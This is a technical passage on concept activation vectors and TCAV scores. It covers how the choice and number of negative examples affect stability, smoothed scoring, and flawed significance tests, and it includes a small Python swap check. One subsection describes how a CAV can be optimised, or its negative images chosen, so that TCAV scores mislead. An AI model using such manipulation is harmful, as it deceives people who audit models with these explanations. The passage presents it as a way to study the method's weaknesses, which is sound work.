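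They also prove a bound for a support vector machine that gives both sets equal total weight. Replacing one of the *N* negatives changes only 1/*N* of the average error on the negatives, and the penalty keeps the vector from moving more than 2*K*/(*λN*), where *K* is the maximum length of an activation vector. Combining the effects of all *N* replacements gives a bound of 2*K*²/(*λ*²*N*) on the total variance. The proof doesn't assume that the CAV converges, and it also covers concept activation regions, a variant of CAVs with curved boundaries.

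### Tests on images, tables and text

Wenkmann and Garreau tested these predictions with between 10 and 300 negatives. For each number, they trained 50 CAVs on separate draws and measured how much the CAVs varied, then repeated the procedure ten times. The pools they drew from ranged from 1,000 images to 50,000 texts.

The image experiments used ResNet-50 and three other classifiers, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". The experiments on tables used a small network trained to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as the concepts. The text experiments used a BERT film-review classifier and SmolLM2, a small language model, with groups of adjectives as the concepts. Other experiments used CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, which handle both images and text.

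Variability fell in all these settings, and Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly 1/*N*, but the curves they fitted are less uniform. Each has the form *a*/*N* + *b*, where *b* is the variability that remains however many negatives are used. According to the theory, *b* should be zero. The table gives the fits for one layer of ResNet-50 and the variability they imply at each end of the range.

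| Method | Fitted curve | With 10 negatives | With 300 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/*N* + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/*N* + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | 3.01/*N* + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If variability followed a pure 1/*N* law, using 30 times as many negatives would leave 3% of it. The actual share left is 5% for the difference of means, 14% for logistic regression, and 63% for the support vector machine, where nearly all of it comes from the floor. Over this range, the 1/*N* law therefore describes the difference of means well, logistic regression fairly well, and the support vector machine hardly at all.

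If the researchers scaled the CAVs to length 1, as seems likely from the size of these numbers, the variability equals 1 minus the average cosine similarity. With 60 negatives, the fits would give similarities of 0.87 for the difference of means and 0.46 for the support vector machine. The *FastCAV* figures for ResNet50 were 0.82 and 0.40, so the two studies agree quite well.

Given what Martin found, randomness in training may explain the support vector machine's floor. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the classifier's random starting point made almost no difference, but they tested logistic regression in the small census network, so their result is weak evidence about support vector machines in a large image classifier. The imbalance between the sets could also contribute, because the support vector machine's weights shrink towards zero as negatives are added.

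The choice of layer, the scaling of the activations and the training algorithm all changed the amount of variability, but not the general downward trend. Conceptual sensitivities also became more stable at a rate of 1/*N*. TCAV scores often did not, because they depend only on the signs of the sensitivities, and a sensitivity close to zero can change sign even when the error in the CAV is very small.

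### Choosing the number of negatives

When analysts plan to use the vector itself, for example to remove a bias from a network or steer its behaviour, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means with as many negatives as is practical, to get a stable direction. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend averaging over several runs with fewer negatives each.

The difference of means is also fast to compute. *FastCAV* reports that its method took 0.4 seconds per CAV for Inception v3, compared with 45 seconds for a support vector machine, and was 46 times faster on average across networks. An analyst can also compute the mean of the random photos once per layer and use it for every concept. The CAVs then share a sampling error, but with thousands of negatives this error is small.

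When Martin used the original TCAV code, it cut every set to the size of the smallest one, so 500 random photos and 50 striped ones would have become 50 of each. Analysts who want more negatives may have to change this setting. If they train a classifier, they may also need to give the concept images more weight so that it doesn't favour the larger set, which isn't necessary with the difference of means.

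How many negatives are enough depends on the network and the concept. An analyst can estimate the number from a small trial. If difference-of-means vectors from separate draws of *N* negatives have an average cosine similarity of *c*, then with *k* times as many negatives the similarity should be about

1 / ( 1 + (1 − *c*) / (*kc*) ).

This follows from the 1/*N* rule, because the vectors' common part stays the same while the variance of the random part is divided by *k*. The table applies the formula to two of the *FastCAV* networks.

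| Network | 60 negatives (measured) | 240 negatives | 600 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

These figures are averages over many concepts and layers, so some concepts will need more negatives. *FastCAV* recommends at least 60 examples per concept because accuracy stayed high above that number. But at 60 examples the CAV directions were still far from stable, so accuracy is a poor guide to how many negatives a stable CAV needs.

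Language models show a similar pattern. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes vectors computed as the average difference between paired examples with and without a behaviour. Vectors from larger samples were generally closer to a reference vector from 500 pairs, but how quickly they converged varied between datasets. Because the samples came from those same 500 pairs, the similarity had to approach 1 as the samples grew, so the test probably makes the vectors look more stable than they would with fresh data.

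### What more negatives cannot fix

Drawing more negatives does not remove the error that comes from having a limited number of concept images. Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem leaves this error out by keeping those images fixed. In separate experiments, they found that using more concept images also made the CAV more stable.

In layer mixed8, Martin found that the average distance of an image from the mean of its set was 75 for striped textures, 99 for grassland and 108 for random photos. From these distances we can roughly estimate that, if an analyst draws 50 concept images and 50 random photos as negatives, the negatives cause about two-thirds of the variance of a difference-of-means vector for "striped", but only about half for "grassland". The rest of the variance comes from the concept images, so adding more random photos would not reduce it.

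The pool of random images can also be a limit. If an analyst repeatedly draws negatives from a pool of 1,000 images, the mean of the negatives approaches the mean of that pool, which is only a sample of the photos the analyst could have collected.

A larger sample also can't correct a poor choice of background. In the earlier three-unit example, random photos gave a CAV 59 degrees from a pure stripe direction. The background's variances add up to 11, so the variability is 0.22 with 50 negatives and 0.00022 with 50,000. With 50,000 negatives, an analyst would get almost the same vector from every draw, but it would still be 59 degrees from the pure stripe direction.

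Tětková and colleagues compared the effect of redrawing the negatives with the effect of changing the image source. When they redrew only the negatives, CAVs had similarities of 0.59 to 0.86. When they took all the images from Pascal VOC, a standard labelled collection, instead of Wikimedia Commons, the new CAVs had similarities of only 0.15 to 0.5 with the old ones. This changed the concept images as well as the negatives, so it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the negatives. But an analyst using only one of the sources could not have discovered the difference by drawing more negatives from it.

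## When a change of negatives changes a concept's measured importance

Changing the negative set changes the CAV, but not necessarily the TCAV score. The score depends only on the signs of the conceptual sensitivities, so it stays the same unless some photo's sensitivity changes sign. Whether that happens depends on the network's gradients as well as the negatives.

### When one photo changes sign

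Let *g* be the gradient of the zebra score for one photo. With a difference-of-means vector, the photo's sensitivity to "striped" has the same sign as

*g* · *m*(positive) − *g* · *m*(negative).

Replacing negative set *A* with negative set *B* changes only the second term, so the sign reverses exactly when *g* · *m*(positive) lies between *g* · *m*(*A*) and *g* · *m*(*B*).

Apart from a constant, *g* · *m* is the average zebra score a set of images would get if the network behaved everywhere as it does near this photo. The sign therefore reverses when the striped swatches would score higher than one negative set and lower than the other.

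In the three-axis example, the striped swatches average (4, 5, 0), the random photos (1, 1, 3), and the swatches of other textures (1, 5, 0). The table adds four zebra photos with invented gradients.

| Gradient *g* | *g* · striped | *g* · random | *g* · textures | Sensitivity, random negatives | Sensitivity, texture negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5, 1) | 1.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 3 |
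| (2, 0, 0.5) | 8 | 3.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (1, 0, 1.5) | 4 | 5.5 | 1 | −1.5 | 3 |
| (1, −1, 0.5) | −1 | 1.5 | −4 | −2.5 | 3 |

The TCAV score is 0.25 with random photos as negatives and 1.0 with other textures. Stripes and outdoor scenery both raise the zebra score in all four photos, but the swatches lack scenery, so the CAV trained with random negatives points away from it. That CAV also points towards textures that fill the frame, which lower the zebra score in the first and fourth photos. In three photos, these two effects together outweigh the gain from stripes.

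How the analyst computes the CAV can also reverse the sign of a sensitivity. Correcting for the spread of the random photos gave the CAV (3, 4, −0.33), which gives scenery only a small negative weight. The first photo's sensitivity is then 3 − 2 − 0.33 = 0.67 instead of −2. The third photo's sensitivity also becomes positive, so the score rises from 0.25 to 0.75, although neither set of images has changed.

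For a penalised logistic regression, the condition applies to weighted means instead of plain ones. New negatives also change the weights of the positives, so an analyst can't predict a reversal from the plain means alone.

### Why counting signs magnifies small changes

Suppose the analyst uses a mix of random photos and texture swatches as negatives. As the share of random photos rises, each sensitivity moves steadily from its value in the last column of the table to its value in the column before. The fourth photo's sensitivity falls below zero when random photos make up 55% of the negatives, the first photo's at 60% and the third's at 67%. Going from 54% to 67% random photos turns the CAV by only 6 degrees but lowers the TCAV score from 1.0 to 0.25.

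Turning the CAV by some angle can reverse the sign of the directional derivative only for photos whose gradients are within that angle of perpendicular to the CAV. A small turn can therefore change the score substantially if many gradients are nearly perpendicular, and even a large turn may leave it unchanged.

The extreme case occurs near the network's output. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score must be exactly 0 or 1 if the rest of the network only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds constants. Every photo then has the same gradient, so all the sensitivities change sign together. Many image classifiers meet this condition after their last convolutional layer, where only an average and a final set of weights remain.

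In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of the scores they got from Captum's default settings were exactly 0 or 1, which they attribute to the same feature of the last layers. Such a score shows only which side of the perpendicular the CAV lies on, not how close it is, so it can seem more decisive than it is.

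An experiment by Aslam and colleagues shows that a concept's measured importance can change from run to run. They tested how the concept "necktie" affected the class "not blonde" in photos of celebrities. At the last convolutional layer of Inception v3, support vector machines gave an average score of 0.533 over 30 runs. Each run had to score 0 or 1, so 16 runs must have scored 1 and 14 scored 0. The difference of means scored 1 in every run.

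### Why more negatives may not settle the score

More negatives make the CAV and the conceptual sensitivities steadily more stable, but Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the TCAV score often levelled off. They attribute this to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity is zero or near zero.

Suppose a photo's sensitivity would be *μ* with unlimited negatives, and that with *N* negatives it has a normally distributed error with standard deviation *σ*/√*N*. The probability that it comes out positive is

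Φ( √*N* *μ*/*σ* ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. If *μ* is zero, this probability is ½ for every *N*. More negatives bring the sensitivity closer to zero, but its sign remains a coin toss. Using many zebra photos doesn't necessarily average this out, because they all share the same CAV and can change sign together.

Only photos with *μ* exactly zero keep the variance from falling to zero as the number of negatives grows. Photos with *μ* close to zero make it fall more slowly. If *μ* is 5% of *σ*, the sensitivity is positive 64% of the time with 50 negatives, 81% with 300 and 99.98% with 5,000. Wenkmann and Garreau used at most 300 negatives, so some of their plateaus may be slow declines.

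They also fitted curves to the variance of the score. The table converts some of these into standard deviations of the TCAV score.

| Network and layer | Type of CAV | With 10 negatives | With 300 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Difference of means | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ResNet-50, layer2 | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| BERT, encoder layer 4 | Logistic regression | 0.24 | 0.15 |
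| Census network, fc_in | Difference of means | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Census network, fc_in, "male" | Support vector machine | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The standard deviation falls in every row, but by less than the factor of about 5.5 expected under a pure 1/*N* law. For "striped" and the other textures in ResNet-50, the remaining variation is too small to matter much. In the census network, a single run could still easily mislead.

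### Replacing the sign with a smooth function

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor and colleagues address this instability by counting each photo as Φ(*αS*), where *S* is its sensitivity, rather than as 1 if *S* is positive and 0 otherwise. A photo with a sensitivity near zero then counts as about ½, while one with a sensitivity far from zero still counts as nearly 0 or 1. A very large *α* brings back the original score, and a very small *α* makes every photo count as ½.

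The right scale differs between photos, because the same error in the CAV matters more for some gradients than for others. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its standard error, *τ*, and average Φ(*κS*/*τ*) over the class. They propose two values for *κ*:

- With *κ* = 1, each photo counts as the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming that all values were equally likely beforehand.
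- With *κ* = 1/√(*s* − 1), the result has the same expected value as the average score from *s* separate CAVs, each trained on an equal share of the examples. Its variance is never larger than that of the average.

For a difference-of-means vector, the standard error is easy to estimate. An analyst takes the dot product of the photo's gradient with each example's activations and calculates the variance of these numbers within each set. Then

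*τ*² = variance(positives)/*n*₂ + variance(negatives)/*n*₁,

where *n*₂ and *n*₁ are the sizes of the two sets. This avoids having to estimate a covariance matrix for thousands of units.

The next table applies the first choice, *κ* = 1, to the mixtures of random photos and texture swatches. It assumes 100 negatives, a fixed concept set, and a texture variance of 1 on every axis.

| Share of random photos | Original TCAV score | α-TCAV score |
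|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 54% | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 67% | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Smoothing softens the jump between 54% and 67%, where several sensitivities are close to zero. It leaves the first and last rows unchanged because the sensitivities there are far from zero compared with their sampling error. α-TCAV accounts for uncertainty about which negatives the analyst drew, but it can't correct for the choice of background.

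Schnoor and colleagues tested their method on photos of birds, using a fixed ResNet-18 with a small nonlinear network on top. They measured ten attributes for ten species with 40, 160 or 400 examples, and redrew the examples 250 times in each setting. The original score was always the most variable. The version with *κ* = 1/√(*s* − 1), where *s* was 5, varied least and stayed close to the average from five separate CAVs. For every method, the variance fell with more examples, but generally more slowly than 1/*N*.

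They also checked how well each photo's value predicted the sign given by a CAV computed from a larger set of reference examples. The version with *κ* = 1 did best when this reference CAV pooled all the examples. But some attributes are more common in certain species, so a pooled CAV may partly represent those species. When the reference instead compared birds with and without the attribute within each species, the more cautious *κ* = 1/√(*s* − 1) generally did better. For some smoothed scores, the error relative to the within-species reference rose slightly with more data, as sampling noise shrank and the difference between the pooled and within-species contrasts became more visible.

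### One large negative set or several small ones

The two research groups disagree about how to use a limited number of examples. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the random photos into several sets, training a CAV on each and averaging the TCAV scores. The variance of the average score fell as they divided 2,000 random photos into more sets. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all the examples and smoothing the score.

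The table compares these options under the normal model above, with 400 examples in total. The "clear" photo has a true sensitivity of 0.1*σ*, which is two standard errors above zero when all the examples go into one CAV. The "neutral" photo has a true sensitivity of zero.

| Method | Clear photo: average | Clear photo: standard deviation | Neutral photo: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CAV, counting signs | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
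| 5 CAVs from 80 examples each | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 20 CAVs from 20 examples each | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| One CAV, *κ* = 1 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| One CAV, *κ* = ½ (matches 5 CAVs) | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Splitting makes the result for a neutral photo much more repeatable, as Wenkmann and Garreau argue. But it also pulls the clear photo's average towards 0.5, because each smaller set gives a noisier CAV. With 20 CAVs, a concept that definitely helps this photo looks only mildly helpful. A method that always returned 0.5 would have no variance, so low variance is not a sufficient reason to split.

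The smoothed scores offer a better compromise. With *κ* = ½, the average is the same as with five CAVs, and the result varies less for both photos. α-TCAV reduces the instability for a neutral photo but doesn't remove it. More data would not reduce any of the figures in the last column if the number of CAVs and *κ* stayed the same.

Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which examples are scarce. Wenkmann and Garreau use all the concept images in every run and split only the random photos. Schnoor and colleagues split both sets in their analysis, which is a bigger drawback when an analyst has only 50 concept images. For difference-of-means vectors, using all the examples at once and smoothing the score seems better, because the standard error is easy to estimate. For other classifiers, where it is harder to estimate, an analyst can at least use several runs to see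 how much the score varies.

### An attack on the vector

In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor and colleagues describe an attack that can push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1. For each class, the attacker chooses the sign that the sensitivities should avoid. An optimiser then adjusts the entries of the CAV until few inputs have sensitivities with that sign, using a smooth function in place of the count. They demonstrate the attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, and show how two sets of target signs shift the sensitivities of three classes.

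The paper uses this to illustrate how strongly CAVs can depend on the non-concept examples. But the procedure it describes changes the vector directly, without selecting or altering any negative images. Schnoor and colleagues call it a worst case. The procedure shows that some vector produces misleading scores, but not that an analyst could get this vector from a plausible negative set. In a layer with many units, the existence of such a vector is unsurprising.

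An attacker who wanted a difference-of-means CAV to point in the direction of a vector *w* would need negative images whose mean is *m*(positive) − *cw* for some positive number *c*. This may be possible in simple cases. If the negatives are swatches with bolder stripes and a mean of (5, 5, 0), the CAV for "striped" is (−1, 0, 0), which points away from stripes and gives a TCAV score of 0 for the four zebra photos. Anyone who looked at the negatives would notice the problem, but a report that named only the positive set would hide it.

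### Reversals in published experiments

A change of negatives can affect a conclusion in three ways. It can reverse the sign, moving the score from one side of 0.5 to the other. It can remove significance, so that scores from repeated runs no longer differ reliably from 0.5 under the test that Kim and colleagues proposed. It can also change the ranking, so that one concept overtakes another, even if both stay on the same side of 0.5.

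The clearest example of a reversed sign comes from Martin, whose runs for stripes and zebras at layer mixed9 scored both above and below 0.5. In a preliminary comparison, Martin kept the training images for "striped" fixed, and the score still changed dramatically with the negatives. Since the average was close to 0.5, stripes probably had no dependable effect at that layer, and single runs probably suggested opposite effects by chance.

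The table compares this result with three others.

| Experiment | What changed | Effect on the score | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, stripes and zebras | Random photos, plus the split and the training seed | Runs on both sides of 0.5 | Reversed sign between runs |
| Nicolson and colleagues, skin lesions | Random negatives to concept-absent ones | No qualitative change | No reversal |
| Schnoor and colleagues, birds | Pooled examples to comparisons within species | Considerable differences for some attributes and species | Changed score |
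| Aslam and colleagues, neckties | Difference of means to a support vector machine | 1.00 to 0.53 | Lost significance |

Only the first two rows are direct evidence about the choice of negatives. In the bird experiment, comparing within species also changed how much each positive example counted. The rankings of attributes may have changed too, but Schnoor and colleagues report rank correlations only between scoring methods. The necktie experiment changed the type of classifier but kept the same kind of negatives.

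Wenkmann and Garreau also warn, using hypothetical scores, that an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. A change like that could make an effect lose its significance.

The evidence for reversals with fixed positives is therefore limited. It shows that redrawing random photos can reverse a near-neutral score, but not how often switching from random to matched negatives reverses a score that is stable under redrawing, as happens in the three-axis example.

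### A swap check

Analysts can test whether the choice of negatives changes a concept's measured importance in their own networks by changing only the negatives and keeping the concept images, layer, type of CAV and class photos fixed. The Python code below runs this test on the three-axis example.

```python
import numpy as np

positives = np.array([[4, 5, 0]])
negatives = {
    "random": np.array([[1, 1, 3]]),
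    "textures": np.array([[1, 5, 0]]),
}
gradients = np.array([
    [1, -0.5, 1], [2, 0, 0.5], [1, 0, 1.5], [1, -1, 0.5]
])

cavs = {}
for name, activations in negatives.items():
    v = positives.mean(axis=0) - activations.mean(axis=0)
    cavs[name] = v / np.linalg.norm(v)
    print(name, np.mean(gradients @ cavs[name] > 0))

print("cosine", cavs["random"] @ cavs["textures"])
```

It prints scores of 0.25 and 1.0 and a cosine similarity of about 0.51. For a real network, each row of `positives` and `negatives` should contain one image's activations, and each row of `gradients` should contain the gradient for one photo of the class.

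It is best to draw several sets of negatives from each kind of background, such as five sets of random photos and five sets of matched negatives. The analyst then reports the score for every set and the cosine similarities between CAVs, both within each background and across backgrounds. If CAVs from the same background are dissimilar, the analyst needs more negatives or a more stable type of CAV. If they are similar to each other but not to those from the other background, the choice of background explains the difference.

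The share of photos whose sensitivity changes sign is also worth reporting. If half the zebra photos switch from positive to negative and the other half from negative to positive, the TCAV score stays at 0.5 even though the sensitivity of every photo has changed sign.

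## Random concepts as the baseline for significance tests

Suppose "striped" scores 0.8 for zebras with every negative set an analyst tries. To judge whether 0.8 is unusual, the analyst needs to know how a set of images with nothing in common would score. Random images provide this baseline and also serve as negatives.

### Two tests under one name

Kim and colleagues train the CAV for a concept many times, typically 500, with the same concept images and different random negatives each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean of the TCAV scores differs from 0.5:

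*t* = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √*R*),

where *R* is the number of runs. They reason that a meaningful concept should score consistently from run to run.

The official TCAV code runs a different test. Its `plot_results()` function, which summarises the scores, compares the concept's mean score with the mean score of random CAVs at the same layer. If the p-value is above 0.05, the function replaces the concept's bar in the chart with a bar of height 0.01 and an asterisk. A reader could easily mistake this short bar for a score near 0.

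The two tests can disagree. The table shows the results of both on scores that Martin reported for Inception v3, from 25 runs per concept and 10 random CAVs per class and layer. Standard deviations are in brackets. The last column uses Welch's t-test, which Nicolson and colleagues prefer. Unlike the test in the official code, it doesn't assume that the two groups of scores have equal variances.

| Concept, class and layer | Concept scores | Random CAV scores | p, against 0.5 | p, against random CAVs | p, Welch's test |
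|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, zebra, mixed8 | 0.79 (0.071) | 0.57 (0.209) | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Grassland, lion, mixed6 | 0.56 (0.074) | 0.55 (0.101) | < 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Dots, zebra, mixed10 | 0.90 (0.274) | 0.61 (0.498) | < 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Grassland differs clearly from 0.5 but not from random CAVs. For dots, the result depends on the assumption about variances. The p-values are probably all too small because Martin's 25 runs were not independent. They combined only five negative sets with five splits of the images.

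Testing many concepts also produces false positives. An analyst who tests ten concepts at five layers should expect two or three at the 0.05 level even if no concept matters. Li suggests correcting for the number of concepts, but the official function makes no correction.

### Why random CAVs average 0.5

Suppose *A* and *B* are random sets of the same size from the same pool, and the CAV that points from *B* to *A* gives a score of *s*. As with relative CAVs, swapping the sets reverses the CAV and changes the score to 1 − *s*.

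The analyst was equally likely to draw the two sets in the opposite order, so *s* and 1 − *s* have the same probability distribution and therefore the same mean:

E[*s*] = 1 − E[*s*], so E[*s*] = 0.5.

The mean TCAV score of random CAVs is 0.5 for any network, class or pool of images, provided that the two random sets are interchangeable and no sensitivity is exactly zero. A sensitivity of zero counts as "not positive" whichever set is treated as the concept, so if a tenth of the photos have zero sensitivity, the mean falls to 0.45. Pfau and colleagues count zeros as positive, which would raise it to 0.55. Comparing a concept with actual random CAVs avoids this problem because zeros affect both groups.

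Martin's results suggest that meaningless concepts approach the baseline. When Martin added 10 or 50 random images to the 34 striped ones used for training, the score for zebras at layer mixed6 generally fell towards 0.51, the average for random CAVs at that layer.

### Why the spread can still be wide

Symmetry determines the mean of the random scores but not their spread. They could all be close to 0.5, or half could be 0 and half 1.

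If the signs of the sensitivities were independent across photos, random CAVs would have scores with a standard deviation of only 0.04 for a class of 150 photos. But all the photos share one CAV, so their signs can be correlated. If *K* is the number of photos and *r* is the average correlation between the signs for two photos, the variance of the score is

¼ ( 1/*K* + (1 − 1/*K*) *r* ).

The table shows Martin's results for zebras and the correlation they imply. Each random CAV came from two sets of 50 random photos.

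| Layer | Mean score | Standard deviation | Implied correlation *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed4 | 0.51 | 0.068 | 0.01 |
| mixed6 | 0.51 | 0.107 | 0.04 |
| mixed8 | 0.57 | 0.209 | 0.17 |
| mixed9 | 0.56 | 0.322 | 0.41 |
| mixed10 | 0.61 | 0.498 | 0.99 |

In mixed10, about six of the ten random CAVs must have scored near 1 and the others near 0, so any one of them alone would have looked like a decisive result. For lions, cabs and aircraft carriers, the spread of scores also grew in layers closer to the output, probably because the gradients of different photos become more alike. Nicolson and colleagues don't run TCAV on final layers where the photos share one gradient and every score is 0 or 1.

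Larger random sets would not narrow this spread, because adding images shortens the difference between the means of two random sets but leaves its direction just as random. This is an extreme case of the instability that Wenkmann and Garreau found in TCAV scores.

Martin proposed using random CAVs to set a threshold, so that only sensitivities clearly above the noise count towards the score. The threshold is the mean sensitivity to the random CAVs plus two standard deviations. Martin calculated it from 20 random CAVs and 150 zebra photos at mixed10, where stripes and dots had the same ordinary score. In one example, a threshold of 0.05 removed nearly all the noise without reducing the score for stripes.

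The 3,000 sensitivities behind the threshold come from only 20 vectors, and at this layer each vector's sensitivities almost always have the same sign across photos, so the estimate is based on about 20 independent draws. A threshold also makes a concept that lowers the class score look the same as one with no effect, since both score about 0.

### How random sets are paired and reused

Analysts use very different numbers of random sets. The plotting function in the official code defaults to 100. The example command for ACE, the automatic method from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), uses 40. Li describes an example with 10. Kim and colleagues give an example with only 2 on their software package's page, which is far too few for a useful test.

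Nicolson and colleagues train random CAVs on pairs of random sets and use the mean score of these CAVs at each layer as that layer's null. They interpret a concept as helping or harming the class depending on whether its score is above or below the null. The null was often very close to 0.5.

Pairing 30 random sets gives 435 random CAVs, but the pairs share sets, so their scores are not independent. In a layer where every score is 0 or 1, a score shows only which of two sets ranks higher along the shared gradient. The mean of the 435 scores then has a standard deviation of 0.064, compared with 0.024 for independent scores. This is about the precision that 60 independent random CAVs would give, so a t-test that ignores the sharing overstates the precision of the baseline. Adding each pair in the opposite order would not help, because the average would then be exactly 0.5 regardless of the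 images (unless some sensitivities are zero).

The official plotting function can also use a single "random counterpart". The baseline then contains only the runs in which that set served as the concept. Its average may not be near 0.5, because the same set is always the positive one.

Captum's image tutorial has a similar problem because it uses the same random set as the positive one in all three random pairs. In a layer where all the photos have the same gradient, this set has a 50% chance of ranking highest or lowest of the four random sets. The three scores would then be all 1 or all 0, so a meaningless set would look perfectly consistent.

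The tutorial never compares the scores for stripes with those of random CAVs. Its t-test compares them with the scores of the opposing random sets, which are just the stripe scores subtracted from 1. The test is really a test against 0.5, but it treats the mirrored scores as extra data:

*t*(Captum) = √2 × *t*(against 0.5).

With four random sets and normally distributed scores, this gives a false positive rate of 18% instead of the intended 5%. Captum's *TCAV NLP* tutorial uses the same test on text, with five sets of poem fragments, and the rate is again about 18%. The tutorial has no pairs of random sets. The library returns only the scores, so users can easily substitute a better test.

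### How a random set can pass the test

Adding more runs can make these tests less reliable. Each run redraws the negatives but keeps the same concept images, so the tests don't account for variation between samples of concept images. Schnoor and colleagues count this variation among the main limits on CAVs.

Suppose the "concept" is 50 random photos, and all the zebra photos have the same gradient in the layer being tested. In each run, the concept scores 1 if it ranks above the random negative set along that gradient, and 0 otherwise. If the concept set ranks above 70% of random sets, its average score approaches 0.7 as the analyst adds runs. Any other rank was equally likely, so the long-run average of a meaningless set could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

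With 10 runs, such a set would be significant 36% of the time in a t-test against 0.5 at the 0.05 level. With 500 runs, the rate would rise to 91%, because the standard error shrinks while the average stays the same. Comparing the set with the mean of 500 independent random CAVs hardly helps, since the rate is still about 88%. The problem is smaller in earlier layers, where results vary more from photo to photo.

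A fairer baseline treats random sets exactly like the real concept. The analyst picks a random set as a pretend concept, trains CAVs for it against the same negatives as the real one, and averages its scores. The analyst repeats this for 100 pretend concepts, then checks whether the real concept's average is further from 0.5 than at least 95 of theirs. This requires about 100 times as many CAVs, but computing each one as a difference of means takes little compute.

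### Shuffled labels

Pfau and colleagues train each CAV to separate one concept from several others, such as stripes from dots and zigzags. To make null concepts for the baseline, they randomly shuffle the labels among the same images and retrain, so the set labeled "striped" contains all three textures. They repeat this up to 500 times.

The p-value is the share of shuffled CAVs whose scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept's score. This compares the concept's score with the whole distribution of null scores, not just their mean, so more shuffles make the p-value more precise without making a meaningless concept look more significant.

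Pfau and colleagues measured false positives by testing concepts on seemingly unrelated classes. The table shows how often textures appeared to matter for great white sharks in GoogLeNet, before correction for multiple tests. For their own score, they move the activations a fixed distance along the CAV and check whether the class probability rises, instead of using a gradient.

| Test | Their score | TCAV score |
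|---|---|---|
| t-test | 93% | 100% |
| Comparison with random directions | 40% | 80% |
| Comparison with shuffled labels | 13% | 60% |

The high rates for the t-test fit the calculation above. Shuffled labels did much better, and after a correction for multiple tests, the method had no false positives for sharks, or for colours and aprons. But the evidence is limited. The percentages suggest only 15 tests, from three textures at five layers, so 13% would mean two false positives. Nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks. Pfau and colleagues considered using an untrained network, where the truth is known, but its CAVs are often less accurate, so the results might not apply to trained networks.

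Random directions may have done worse because they ignore how activations vary. Suppose random photos have variances of (1, 1, 9) in the three-unit layer, and two zebra photos have gradients (1, 0, 1) and (−1, 0, 1). The two zebra photos' sensitivities have the same sign for half of all random directions, but for about 80% of random CAVs, because random CAVs tend to point along the outdoor axis. Random directions therefore give scores closer to 0.5, which makes ordinary scores look unusual.

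Shuffling has limits too. In a layer where every CAV scores 0 or 1, all the shuffled scores are as far from 0.5 as the concept's, so no concept can be significant. If the original sets are striped swatches and random photos, shuffling mixes their framing and style as well as their stripes. A significant result then shows that some difference between the sets matters, but that difference may not be the stripes.

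### When the wrong feature beats the baseline

Even with random baselines, a concept that the network ignores can pass the significance test. Suppose the network ignores stripes and recognises zebras only by texture that fills the frame, so every photo has the gradient (0, 1, 0). With random photos as negatives, the CAV for "striped" is (3, 4, −3), and its TCAV score is 1. The TCAV scores of random CAVs average 0.5. "Striped" can therefore easily pass the test, and so can "dotted", whose CAV is (0, 4, −3).

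Martin found signs of this problem at layer mixed9. The classifier for stripes recognised only 44 of 150 zebra photos as striped, and Martin suspected that it had learned to detect stripes that fill the whole image, as in many of the concept images. When Martin added one zebra photo with stripes only in the middle to the positive set, the number rose to 136 and the TCAV score rose from 0.54 to 0.61. Comparing the CAV with random CAVs could not have revealed what the classifier had learned.

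A better baseline for this purpose is a coherent concept that should not matter to the class but comes from the same source as the concept being tested. For striped swatches, this could be swatches of other textures, with a vector for each texture trained against the same random photos. For the adjectives in Captum's text tutorial, it could be words for colours surrounded by the same full stops.

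Martin's results for dots allow a small version of this comparison. The table shows average scores for zebras, computed using the difference of means and 50 random negatives.

| Layer | Striped | Dotted |
|---|---|---|
| mixed4 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| mixed6 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| mixed8 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| mixed9 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| mixed10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

From mixed6 to mixed9, dotted swatches scored far below 0.5, so the format they share with striped swatches probably doesn't explain the high scores for stripes and may even have lowered them. At mixed9, the score of 0.58 for stripes looks like a weak effect compared with 0.5, but a strong one compared with the 0.10 for dots. At mixed10, dots scored as high as stripes, so the perfect score for stripes is no evidence that stripes in particular matter there.

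Dots may lower the model's zebra score, in which case they are not a neutral baseline. With a dozen or more unrelated textures, an analyst could see whether dots are unusual and where stripes rank among the textures.

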